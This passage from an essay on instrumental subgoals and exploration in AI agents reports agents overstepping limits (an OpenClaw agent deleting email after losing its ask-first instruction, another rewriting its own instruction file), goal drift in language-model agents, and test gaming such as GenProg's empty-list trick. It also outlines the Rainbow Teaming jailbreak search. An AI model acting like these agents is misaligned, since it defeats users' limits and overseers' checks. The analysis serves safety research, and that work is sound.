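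### Experiments that can't be undone

An agent searching for new subgoals can make mistakes it can't undo. For example, a paperclip agent might burn down its factory while testing a new furnace. Much of reinforcement learning theory leaves out this risk by assuming an ergodic environment, where no mistake is permanent.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied exploration without this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They considered asymptotically optimal agents such as Inq, whose performance in any computable environment eventually approaches the best still possible. They proved that, under certain assumptions, for any given event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it.

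If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it has permanently lost the chance to destroy itself. They argue that this would be a severe loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, since people who can't access anything dangerous can't do much. The theorem holds for any event, so it also covers harm to people.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries an unusual furnace setting 20 times, gets poor results, and never tries it again. One of the computable environments matches the real world exactly until the twenty-first attempt, then gives the highest possible reward forever. The agent has no evidence to distinguish that environment from the real world, so it would miss the reward there. To be optimal in every environment, it has to keep trying the setting, no matter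 how many times it has had poor results.

Disaster follows from the repetition. If each attempt has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of causing the event, then the chance of avoiding it through $n$ attempts is at most

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. With a 1% risk each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

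The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly the highest possible reward forever. An agent that already had such a reward could stop exploring without missing anything. The opportunity to cause the event must also keep coming back, since an agent that passes a trap only once may never fall into it. Specifically, a recognisable situation must recur infinitely often, and some fixed plan, if followed from there, must cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For agents that meet only the weak standard of optimality, the situation must also take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

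These conditions make the theorem less alarming than its title. It applies over unlimited time and doesn't establish when the disaster would happen, and a designer has little reason to want an agent that is optimal in every conceivable world. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. By the theorem's standard, he explored too little because he never tested this and so never ruled it out.

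An agent that explores only when it expects to gain, such as AIXI, can stop exploring, so it doesn't meet that standard and isn't covered. Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. One always gives half a point. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and a full point after that. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come, and it discounts the future by 10% a step.

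At the start, the second action has a one-in-four chance of already giving a reward. Trying it once has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for playing safe, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the action again at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the action will ever start giving a reward is now below 1%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent then has no reason to try again, although it would miss out on half a point per step if the action did start giving a reward.

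Such an agent escapes the theorem's conclusion but can still do serious harm, because it weighs only losses to its own goal. In an earlier example, each search had a 1% chance of blowing up the paperclip factory, and an agent with 10,000 days ahead cut its searches from about 50 to about seven, leaving roughly a 7% chance of an explosion. If the explosion would instead destroy a nearby village but spare the factory, an agent that cares only about clips would go back to about 50 searches, with a 39% chance of destroying the village.

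Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. As long as it doesn't plan further and further ahead, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its chance of handing over control falls to zero. The method is only as safe as the mentor. Its performance guarantee is also weaker, because if the mentor never considers stamping, the paperclip agent may never find a better method than bending wire.

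### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described EURISKO, a program that invented heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries. EURISKO scored each heuristic's worth and raised the score when the heuristic contributed to something valuable. One heuristic gained a very high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something good.

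Heuristics were meant to lead to discoveries. This heuristic kept its high rating without making any, because EURISKO rated heuristics by the credit recorded for them and didn't check whether the discoveries would have happened anyway. Like the empty list, it exploited a bad measure, but it also shows how a means can stay in use when it no longer serves its end.

One risk is that an agent will treat a means as having a fixed value of its own. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that an event has instrumental value only because of what it may lead to, so adding up the values of all the steps can count the same benefit more than once. If an order of clips is worth $1,000 and the agent needs both wire and a bending machine to make it, losing either would cost $1,000, but the two together aren't worth $2,000. An agent that stored "wire: $1,000" and never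 updated the entry might keep buying wire after the customer had cancelled.

A rational agent shouldn't make this mistake. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. If a subgoal matters only because it helps with some other goal, the agent has no reason to continue once it has reached that goal or found a better way to reach it. This holds even if the final goal has no finishing point. The paperclip agent, which aims to make as many clips as possible, would never finish, but it would still drop wire as soon as stamping was clearly better.

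This argument is convincing for an agent that works out the value of each subgoal afresh, but training can produce agents that don't. If pursuing wire has always led to reward, training may strengthen a general tendency to pursue wire, whether or not the agent connects wire with clips. The tendency is then a proxy, which accompanied success during training but may not do so later. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives hunger as an example. Hunger helped our ancestors get enough energy to survive and reproduce, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

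Old strategies can also persist because newer ones depend on them. The post *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused* compares values to genes. Later genes had to be compatible with those that evolved earlier, so replacing an early gene would now break many others. The post suggests that people's strategies similarly "become crystallized" and give rise to further strategies. A factory built around wire might keep using it in the same way. That could be rational if switching would take too much effort, so an agent that sticks to an old subgoal hasn't necessarily come to value it for its own sake.

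In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. The final goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but each agent first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that this stage was over, buy low-emission stocks and, as explicitly instructed, sell the high-emission ones it had collected.

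The researchers measured both what the agents bought and what they failed to sell. For the second measure, the drift score was the share of the fund still in high-emission stocks minus the share in a run that never had the temporary goal. Shares of 40% and 5%, for example, would give a score of 0.35.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's buying never drifted in 240 runs. Even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, it drifted only slightly by failing to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Across models and conditions, drift scores were higher for failing to sell than for buying the wrong stocks, so the agents were more likely to leave old investments in place than to add to them.

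To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit stage with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its earlier replies with meaningless sentences. Drift increased with the number of these sentences, which suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

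If the explanation is right, the experiment is weak evidence of intrinsification, because an agent that copies meaningless sentences isn't pursuing them as a goal. But at the end of runs that also included messages urging profit, GPT-4o mini usually described its goal as closer to profit. It's hard to say whether it had adopted a new goal or was summarising what it had been doing, though the fund would have held the wrong stocks in either case.

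Newer models drift less on their own but can pick up drift from other models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation with the goals reversed, so that lowering emissions was the temporary goal and profit the final one. The newer models consistently recognised when the temporary stage had ended, and most then drifted little, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more trouble.

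Menon and colleagues next had each model take over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the temporary goal should have ended. When that goal had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the final goal within ten more steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

It isn't clear that a model has replaced its goal if it can name the right one. Unclear instructions may also explain some of the behaviour, since GPT-5-mini did much better in a related test when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks it already held. The result is more worrying for agents that work in sequence, because a subgoal can remain in the record that one agent leaves for the next, even if the second agent would never have kept it on its own.

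### Do subgoals limit themselves?

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that subgoals come with limits that final goals lack. They imagine someone who only cares about baking one cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if there is no cocoa in the cupboard, getting some from the shop becomes a subgoal, and the person has to do that without melting the oven, because they still need it to bake the cake.

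The same holds for the eggs, the milk and everything else the baker still needs. Nobody has to list these limits, because they follow from the cocoa being for the cake. An agent that handles its subgoals competently will therefore pursue each one in a way that leaves the others achievable, so the paperclip agent won't melt down its bending machine to get more wire.

This difference counts against the picture of an agent that pursues every subgoal to the extreme. But the limits protect only what is useful for the final goal. Baking a cake gives the baker a reason to take care of his own oven, but not his neighbour's. If the neighbour has the last packet of cocoa in town, the baker has a reason to take it. Similarly, the paperclip agent has a reason to take the steel in other people's fences, since using it doesn't interfere with any of the agent's other subgoals.

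The limits also expire as the task progresses. Once the cake is in the oven, the agent no longer needs the leftover eggs, and once the cake is baked, it no longer needs the oven. An agent with an endless goal, such as making paperclips, would look after its tools for longer because it would always have more to make, but it would also have more reason to acquire other people's tools.

Even these limits can disappear if a subgoal persists as a final goal. Suppose years of training have left the paperclip agent valuing wire for its own sake. It would then have a reason to turn the metal in its bending machine into more wire. Wentworth and Lorell's argument depends on the agent remembering what each subgoal is for, and learned proxies and goal drift make that doubtful.

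One possible answer is to build an agent with no final goal, so that every goal is limited by some other. But if each goal has to serve another and the number of goals is finite, the chain of reasons must eventually form a circle. For example, the agent might want wire to keep its machine busy, and want a working machine to use up its wire. Each goal would give the agent a reason to keep the other, but this wouldn't make them good for anyone else, and nothing outside the circle would give the agent a reason to stop.

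### Control and creativity

A designer who could predict every subgoal would have little need for an agent that searches for them. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the resulting tension between control and creativity in open-ended search. They distinguish three things that can differ from each other: what the experimenter hopes to get, including safety (the ideal objective), what the algorithm rewards (the explicit incentives), and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives).

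In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually close to the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about what kind of process will lead somewhere interesting. Evolution, for example, favoured survival and reproduction. This produced human intelligence without rewarding it directly, but people then developed desires that no longer track reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to a regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but can't choose the products. They don't regard every divergence from the incentive as a failure, since much of what people value has little to do with having as many descendants as possible.

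The paperclip agent is easier to control in one respect. Its final goal is stable, so its owner can predict that it will try to make more clips, though not how.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The controlled society would probably make much less progress, but the free one might publish a method for making weapons.

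Attempts to steer living things give mixed evidence about how much control is possible. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused widespread ecological damage without affecting the pest, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations. They propose, among other experiments, running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies ended up in similar places, designers would have some hope of predicting where such a search leads.

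Researchers also want methods that find good solutions without ever testing a catastrophic one, for example by discovering many ways for a robot to move without crashing it into a wall. But a designer often learns that a method is dangerous by trying it. Simulation can replace some trials, but an agent that is safe in simulation may fail in the real world because of details the simulation left out.

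Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, make a stronger claim, that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. They use the definition of Hughes and colleagues, under which an observer with a fixed amount of knowledge will always find some later product harder to predict. A safety check can therefore go out of date. Let $R_t(A)$ be the expected harm from a product $A$, given what the observer knows at time $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most harm the observer will accept. The check fails to cover later products if, for some $t < t' < t^*$,

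$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

So an inspector may rightly approve a paperclip agent's next method and still have no grounds for approving the tenth.

But a product can be hard to predict without being dangerous. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but all a move could do was place a stone on a board. Sheth and colleagues also say that open-ended systems have no fixed objective, and base some of their concerns about alignment on this. But the definition they use allows a fixed objective, since AlphaGo meets it and always aims to win at Go. Their argument about unpredictable products applies to the paperclip agent, but their argument about changing objectives applies only if the agent's final goal changes.

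Their most concrete cases involve OpenClaw, a software agent that people can connect to their own accounts. In one reported incident, a user had told it to ask before acting on her email. When the agent ran short of working memory, its software discarded that instruction but kept the task, and the agent began deleting messages. In another report, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and its user noticed only two weeks later. These are individual reports, not controlled experiments, but they show that an explicit limit is useful only while the agent retains it.

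Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They cite OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry where its users share new skills. This is evidence that one fast-growing product had poor security, but it doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable, because better checks on new skills could improve safety without slowing anything down.

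Some of the proposed remedies would restrict the search itself. A designer could keep an agent close to behaviour already known to be safe, or cap how much it may change at once. Under either rule, the paperclip agent could adjust its bending machine but might never reach stamping. Other remedies would restrict what the agent does with its discoveries, by confining it to an isolated environment or requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. This approach seems better where it is possible, because the agent could freely study stamping, explosives and the neighbours' fences but would still need permission to act.

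Hughes and colleagues also say that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness together, since the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. They consider solving the safety problems a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

### Managing subgoals instead of eliminating them

Willem Fourie (2025), in *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, argues that people should direct instrumental goals towards human ends and put less effort into eliminating them. A revised version, *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, bases this argument on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows because of its own nature, while a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it that way. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts because their goals come from design, training and use.

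Aristotle also held that some things are necessary only given an end. A saw has to be made of something hard if it is to cut wood. Fourie applies this "hypothetical necessity" to AI. Once people give a system an end to pursue over a long time in a particular environment, reaching that end requires certain conditions, and the system will tend to secure them. He therefore sees many instrumental goals as part of the system's structure rather than as malfunctions. He treats others as accidental, the result of training, user requests and infrastructure combining in ways that the system's end doesn't require.

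The argument fits some subgoals better than others. A paperclip agent needs metal, but it doesn't need to search for new methods, because it could bend wire forever and still make clips. Searching is usually useful but not strictly necessary, so a designer can remove it and accept lower output. Fourie's own distinction also allows for eliminating goal drift. If the drift comes from copying past behaviour, the agent's end doesn't require it, and developers lose nothing by training it away.

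Managing the search seems the more sensible aim, because the same activity that finds stolen steel also finds stamping. Managing it may not reduce output much. In an earlier example, each search reduced the paperclip agent's final total by 200 clips. Suppose its owner inspects every new method before the agent tries it, and each inspection reduces the total by another 200 clips. An agent with 10,000 days of production left would then search about 35 times instead of 50, and its total output after these deductions would fall by less than 1%. With only 100 days left, it would fall by about 10%.

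Inspection works only if the owner can recognise a dangerous method by looking at it. This is easy for a new speed setting but much harder for a chemical process the owner has never heard of, so inspection is least reliable for the most original discoveries.

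## Could the search for new subgoals make AI safer or more humane?

Omohundro hoped that the creativity drive would make AI systems more like people. In his Summit talk he worried that the drives for efficiency, self-preservation and acquisition alone would produce an AI that behaved, from a human point of view, like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He expected creativity to counter this by leading AI towards things like music and poetry. According to the LessWrong Wiki, he thought AI would need this drive to show the richness and diversity that people value.

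### Why a paperclip agent might write a symphony

Omohundro's point about signalling offers one reason an agent that makes paperclips might compose music. Suppose a steel supplier gives credit only to capable customers, and credit is worth 1,000 clips to any agent that gets it. Composing a good symphony takes a capable agent as much effort as making 300 clips, and a less capable one as much as making 1,500. The capable agent would gain 700 clips by composing, while the less capable one would lose 500. A supplier who hears a good symphony can therefore conclude that its composer is capable, even though the music has nothing to do with steel.

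In general, a signal separates the two kinds of agent if its benefit $b$ lies between what the signal takes from each of them:

$$c_{\text{capable}} < b < c_{\text{less capable}}$$

If new software later lets any agent compose a symphony for 100 clips, symphonies stop working as a signal and capable agents have to find a harder one. Signalling could therefore produce a stream of new works from agents that don't like any of them.

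Human art may have begun in a similar way. In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro recommended a book by the science writer Tor Nørretranders, which proposes that generosity evolved partly as a sexual signal. People become more attractive by making beautiful things, giving money away or rescuing others from burning buildings, and the rest of society benefits.

But a signal has to be hard to fake, not beautiful, so the paperclip agent could impress the supplier just as well by solving a large, pointless arithmetic problem. It has a reason to choose music only if the supplier likes music, which is plausible if the supplier is a person. Two AI systems might instead inspect each other's code, or leave a deposit that the other keeps if something goes wrong. The efficiency drive that Omohundro himself proposes would push them towards whichever method used the fewest resources.

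He seems to have seen the problem. In the November talk he listed the loss of human values among the dangers of AI and nanotechnology, especially if more efficient agents replace less efficient ones. He said art, music, love and religion are "not necessarily economically efficient", so they could disappear. He also said that AI systems won't be altruistic unless people build altruism into them. The two talks are compatible, because a drive might produce music in some circumstances and competition might remove it in others. But together they give little reason to expect humane results from the drive alone.

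### Yudkowsky on boredom

Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of human qualities, and said that losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future.

Human boredom is selective. Few people are bored by breathing, and a scientist doesn't tire of changing her beliefs when the evidence changes. But playing the same level of a video game forever would be unbearable, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky suggested that people should seek novelty in activities that fall between low-level routines such as breathing and very general ones such as thinking. Roughly, something is novel if it contains something learnable that earlier insights didn't cover.

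In Yudkowsky's view, people want novelty for its own sake, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't. He expected the maximiser to put a lot of resources into research at first, then less and less as discoveries became harder. At every stage it would keep using the best method known so far. His prediction agrees with most of the formal results on when exploration stops.

In another essay of January 2009, *Value is Fragile*, he argued that a future civilisation with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and then replay it for ever. In a 2011 interview he described an AI that takes stars apart to build civilisations full of minds, all living through the same exciting moment. That moment might be well worth having once. He claimed that the mathematics of exploration and exploitation would not supply the missing boredom, because its solution is to find the best option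 and stay with it.

### Tyler's reply

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky on this subject, replied in the essay's comments that boredom is a universal instrumental value. He argued that any efficient searcher in a mostly unexplored space will avoid testing the same region repeatedly, and that boredom shows up in behaviour mainly as this avoidance. In his view, the paperclip maximiser seems immune to boredom only because Yudkowsky described it after it had run out of things worth finding.

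Another participant asked whether this was like saying that an efficient optimiser feels hunger whenever it needs fuel. Tyler replied that he meant behaviour, such as no longer repeating itself, and that his argument did not depend on whether the agent felt anything.

He also doubted that exploration would finish early. Expanding through the galaxy would serve almost any goal, and it requires experiments so large that they would take a very long time. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so an agent spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a million years to cross it. The agent could hardly finish all its research before it started manufacturing.

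Tyler thought human boredom is still partly instrumental, reasoning that evolution couldn't have given people one fixed rate of boredom for everything, since they seldom tire of food or sex but quickly tire of other things. This is true, but an inherited taste can also depend on the task, just as thirst is built in even though it stops after a drink.

Others have defended a similar position by pointing to animals. Parrots and dogs suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders and alligators apparently don't. The animals that get bored tend to have larger brains, and many live long lives in changing environments, where learning is useful. If powerful AI systems had to compete in a constantly changing world, they too would have to keep learning. The comparison is rough, since it treats an animal that sits still as one that doesn't mind sitting still. It also supports Yudkowsky's view in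 one respect. A parrot that pulls out its feathers in an empty cage has nothing to gain from its boredom, so the boredom looks like a built-in feeling rather than a judgement that exploring would be useful.

The exchange then turned to what civilisation is for. Tyler claimed that it maximises entropy (roughly, how far energy has spread out and become useless), which seems no more interesting an aim than making paperclips. An opponent replied that cows produce methane without trying to, and that people want fusion reactors because they want plentiful energy, with entropy as a side effect. The opponent was clearly right about what people want. Tyler could still have said that natural selection led to music and science, though it wasn't aiming at either. But it did so by producing creatures that enjoy music and are curious about the world, and Yudkowsky feared that an AI would lack those built-in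 values.

### How long the search lasts, and what it is worth to people

Tyler and Yudkowsky were arguing about both how long an agent without a built-in taste for novelty would keep searching and whether people would have any reason to care about what it found. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, as four cases show.

| | The search soon ends | The search continues |
|---|---|---|
| **People value the results** | An agent finds a cure for a disease and then manufactures it | An agent keeps writing new songs for a human audience |
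| **People don't value the results** | An agent finds the best way to bend wire and repeats it | An agent keeps finding slightly better alloys for clips that nobody uses |

On the first matter, both men can be right about the same agent. Suppose the paperclip agent spreads to a million stars, and conditions at one star in a thousand call for a new method. It will develop a thousand new methods, and it may still be finding them after a million years, as Tyler expected. At the other 999,000 stars it will build what it has built before. Whether this future is full of discovery or repetition depends on whether we count the years in which something new happens or measure the share of activity that is new.

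Yudkowsky went too far in saying that, without an inherent preference for novelty, exploratory attempts will usually have less expected value than the best policy found so far. That is probably true over an agent's whole life, but early in a long life, when the agent has tried little, exploration often has more expected value, as the search calculations with the paperclip agent showed. His own description of a maximiser that begins with extensive research allows for this.

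Tyler had less to offer on whether the search would make AI more humane. He said there was no good reason why purely instrumental boredom should lead to a worthless future, and that Yudkowsky had given little argument for claiming it would. It is fair to ask Yudkowsky for an argument, but Tyler needs one too, because the search selects results for their usefulness to the agent's goal, without regard to what people enjoy.

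The best case for Tyler's optimism is that useful discoveries are often interesting too. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to collect energy from stars would have to solve hard problems in physics and engineering, and a history of its work might fascinate any scientist who read it. A mathematician might enjoy the agent's theorems even if the agent only wanted them for designing clips. This argument probably holds for some observers, but a maximiser has no reason to leave anyone alive to read the history. A future can also be interesting to study from outside without being good for anyone in it, as wars and epidemics often are.

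In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether most people value novelty as much as Yudkowsky did. He argued that many are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and that they may want a new car for status rather than to learn anything. Yudkowsky replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't eat the same food every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema. Players who race round the same track thousands of times may likewise notice small differences that an outsider would miss, or come back for the company of other players.

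If Hanson is right, a repetitive future would be less of a loss than Yudkowsky thought, but a paperclip factory still wouldn't be worth having. People who are content with repetition want to repeat things they like, and somebody would have to give the AI a reason to care what those things are.

### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. In an interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. When he introduced his AI company, xAI, that July, he argued for making AI "maximally curious" and said that humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He gave the example of Mars, which he said is far less interesting than Earth with people on it. He repeated the idea on the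 Indian investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in late 2025, where he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for AI.

Musk worried that giving an AI explicit moral rules would make it easier to produce the opposite behavior, because a system that represents a well-behaved character in detail also contains most of what it needs to represent a badly behaved one. Curiosity seemed to him a more robust foundation.

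Similarly, Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose reward for compression progress appeared earlier, has long predicted that advanced AI systems will behave like curious scientists, fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation. But he says this fascination will last only as long as they don't fully understand life, and he expects most of them to turn to space, where there are far more resources. He hopes the machines' lack of interest in people will then help keep people safe.

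His qualification follows from his theory, because the compression reward runs out once an agent has nothing left to learn about a subject. People might keep such an agent interested by constantly doing new things, but only if those things contained regularities it hadn't already learned.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander set out the main objections in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). His first is that developers don't know how to give an AI any particular goal reliably, so they can't count on giving it curiosity. If they learned how, they could choose a better goal. This objection applies to every proposal for a safe final goal, and Musk might answer that curiosity is easier to instil than a whole morality. Intrinsic rewards do produce curious behaviour in video games, but they have also produced agents that watch a television showing random images.

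Alexander's other objections assume that the plan succeeds. Leaving society intact may be a poor way to study it. An AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps with simplified people who aren't conscious. Even if it began by watching people flourish, it would eventually know what flourishing looks like and want to see something else. Scientists have sometimes built comfortable colonies to see how contented rats behave, then gone back to experiments such as measuring how long rats swim before they drown.

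The comparison with rats is effective because scientists really are curious about rats. Their curiosity has kept laboratory rats in existence but has done little for most individual rats. An experimenter can find a subject interesting without treating it well, and may learn more from a subject in distress.

A defender of Musk could say that people are not like rats, because each has a different history and together they keep producing new ideas. That strengthens the case for preserving a living civilisation rather than a collection of specimens, but it only weakly supports preserving everyone. A random sample of 10,000 people can estimate most percentages to within about one point. Studying eight billion people, 800,000 times as many, would make the estimate only about 900 times more precise. An AI interested in individual lives would gain more from the larger number, but its designer would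 have to specify that interest, along with a preference for happy lives.

### Instrumental curiosity is a weaker protection

Musk and Schmidhuber both described AI that values understanding for its own sake. An agent with Omohundro's drive has less reason to protect people, because it seeks knowledge about them only where that knowledge would help it pursue its goal.

Suppose the paperclip agent could clear a town and use the land to make another 1,000 clips a day. In the first year, what it learns from the townspeople, such as how to maintain old machines or where to find ore, is worth 3,000 clips a day. The value of each year's new lessons then halves, to 1,500 clips a day in the second year, which is still more than the land would yield, and 750 in the third. From then on, curiosity gives the agent no reason to keep the town.

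The agent might also spare the townspeople because they could fight back, buy clips or do useful work. Any of these could protect them for longer than the information in their heads, but the protection would then come from their bargaining power rather than the agent's curiosity.

Uncertainty strengthens the argument somewhat. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a loss is irreversible and more information will arrive later, it can be worth preserving something even if destroying it looks slightly better now. An agent that clears the town can never consult its people again. If it meets another civilisation in a thousand years, it might wish it knew more about how evolved creatures behave. Some people who think an AI would have instrumental reasons to keep a few humans alive have this kind of historical record in mind.

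This consideration favours keeping whatever preserves the most information with the fewest resources. Detailed recordings, stored DNA and perhaps a small living population would be enough, and most people would not hope for that kind of survival. Instrumental curiosity could therefore delay a disaster or lead an agent to keep some specimens, but it can't support Musk's claim that people would be safe because they are interesting.

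If the hope is wrong, it has practical consequences, because someone who expects safety to follow from intelligence has less reason to spend time designing for it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the belief that AI would inevitably value novelty, variety and the creative spirit as one of a family of common arguments for rushing ahead to build superintelligence.

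### Searching for a model's failures

People can get more dependable benefits by deciding what an AI should search for. For example, it can search for requests that make a language model behave badly, so that developers can correct the model before release. Human testers do this slowly, and an automated search that only tries to maximise harm tends to find one successful trick and then keep producing variations on it.

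Samvelyan, Raparthy, Lupu and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Rainbow Teaming* by searching for failures that differ from one another. They used a method related to novelty search, called MAP-Elites, which fills in a grid. In their main safety experiments one side of the grid listed ten kinds of harm, such as fraud or violence, and the other listed ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. If $d(x)$ is the cell to which prompt $x$ belongs and $f(x)$ is how effective it is, the search tries to find, for every cell $z$,

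$$x_z = \arg\max_{x:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

At each step, the program takes a prompt from the grid and picks a target cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's kind of harm and style. The program sends the new prompt to the model under test, and another language model judges whether the answer is more harmful than the answer to the prompt already in the target cell. If so, the new prompt replaces the old one. A prompt about fraud can thus be turned, over one or more steps, into a successful prompt about violence.

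Samvelyan and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against every model they tested. They then trained one of the models, a version of Llama 2, on safe answers to the kind of prompts the search had found. The training made the model much more resistant without noticeably reducing its general abilities, and when they ran the search again, it had far less success.

The benefit is limited because people chose the kinds of harm and styles of attack in advance, so the search is unlikely to expose a kind of failure that doesn't fit the grid. The search also uses a lot of computing power and depends on a language model to judge what is harmful. The same program could supply attackers with prompts. Its usefulness for safety depends on what developers do with the results.

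### Borrowing a human sense of what is interesting

A grid works when designers know which differences matter. When the number of possible tasks is unlimited, designers can't list them all, and most tasks an agent hasn't done are not worth doing. For example, a paperclip agent could practise making clips 31 millimetres long, then 32, then 33, and improve a little at each.

Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune (2023) addressed this question in *OMNI* (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness). Lehman and Stanley had earlier developed novelty search. OMNI chooses training tasks for a reinforcement-learning agent in two steps. It first tracks changes in the agent's success rate on each task to estimate where the agent is making progress, which rules out tasks that the agent has mastered and tasks that are far beyond it. It then gives a language model a list of what the agent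 can already do and prompts it to identify which other tasks would be interesting. Tasks that the language model labels boring get very little training time.

OMNI's language model was trained on a great deal of human writing about what people find worthwhile, so it serves as a rough stand-in for human judgement. One test in the game Crafter mixed a small number of useful tasks with many trivial variations on them and more than a thousand tasks that were practically impossible. Agents trained with OMNI learned more of the useful tasks than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. Learning progress alone was a poor guide because an agent can keep improving at trivial variations.

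Yudkowsky objected that different pixels in the video game don't make a different experience, but a system that follows only learning progress can treat them as if they do. OMNI avoids this mistake by importing a human sense of which differences matter. OMNI's agents didn't develop that sense by pursuing their tasks, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that human boredom doesn't come automatically with efficient exploration. The evidence is limited because these were small agents in simple worlds, and they weren't choosing tasks to serve a goal of their own.

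OMNI also shows the limits of relying on a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. It uses a language model partly because earlier numerical measures of interestingness failed once algorithms began to optimise them, but the model's judgement could fail in the same way under enough optimisation. Interesting tasks also aren't necessarily safe, since people have found poisons and explosives interesting for centuries.

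### Who sets the question

Developers can also have AI agents do safety research, as Anthropic has done with the automated researchers that Chen Yueh-Han and others described in August 2026. Automated research is closer to Omohundro's picture than Rainbow Teaming is, because a researcher has to decide what to try next and may need many intermediate steps that nobody listed in advance. But people still decide which problem is worth solving and what counts as a solution. An agent given the same freedom and told to increase advertising revenue would have no reason to study safety.

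The choice of measure matters especially here. GenProg passed its sorting tests by returning an empty list, and an automated researcher rewarded for making a model look safe could similarly find a way to do so without making it safer. A person can check a faulty sorting program in seconds, but checking whether a new training method has made a model honest or only made its dishonesty harder to detect may take longer than the research did. Automated safety research is therefore most useful on problems where people can verify an answer more easily than find it.

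These projects show that search can be used for safety when people choose the target, but they provide little evidence about what a drive to search would do without that direction. Rainbow Teaming would search for recipes or chess openings in the same way if someone changed the grid and the judge. Nothing in the search itself favours safety, so the benefit depends on the target people choose.

### Search within limits

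An agent's search for better methods could make safety easier. Limits on what an agent may do usually reduce its output, which gives its owner a reason to relax them. The more methods the agent examines, the less output it loses by rejecting the forbidden ones.

Suppose the output of each new method is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 clips a day, and one method in five is acceptable to the owner and the neighbours. The expected output of the best of $k$ methods is

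$$100\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$$

| Methods examined | Acceptable methods among them | Best of all | Best acceptable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 83 | 50 | 33 |
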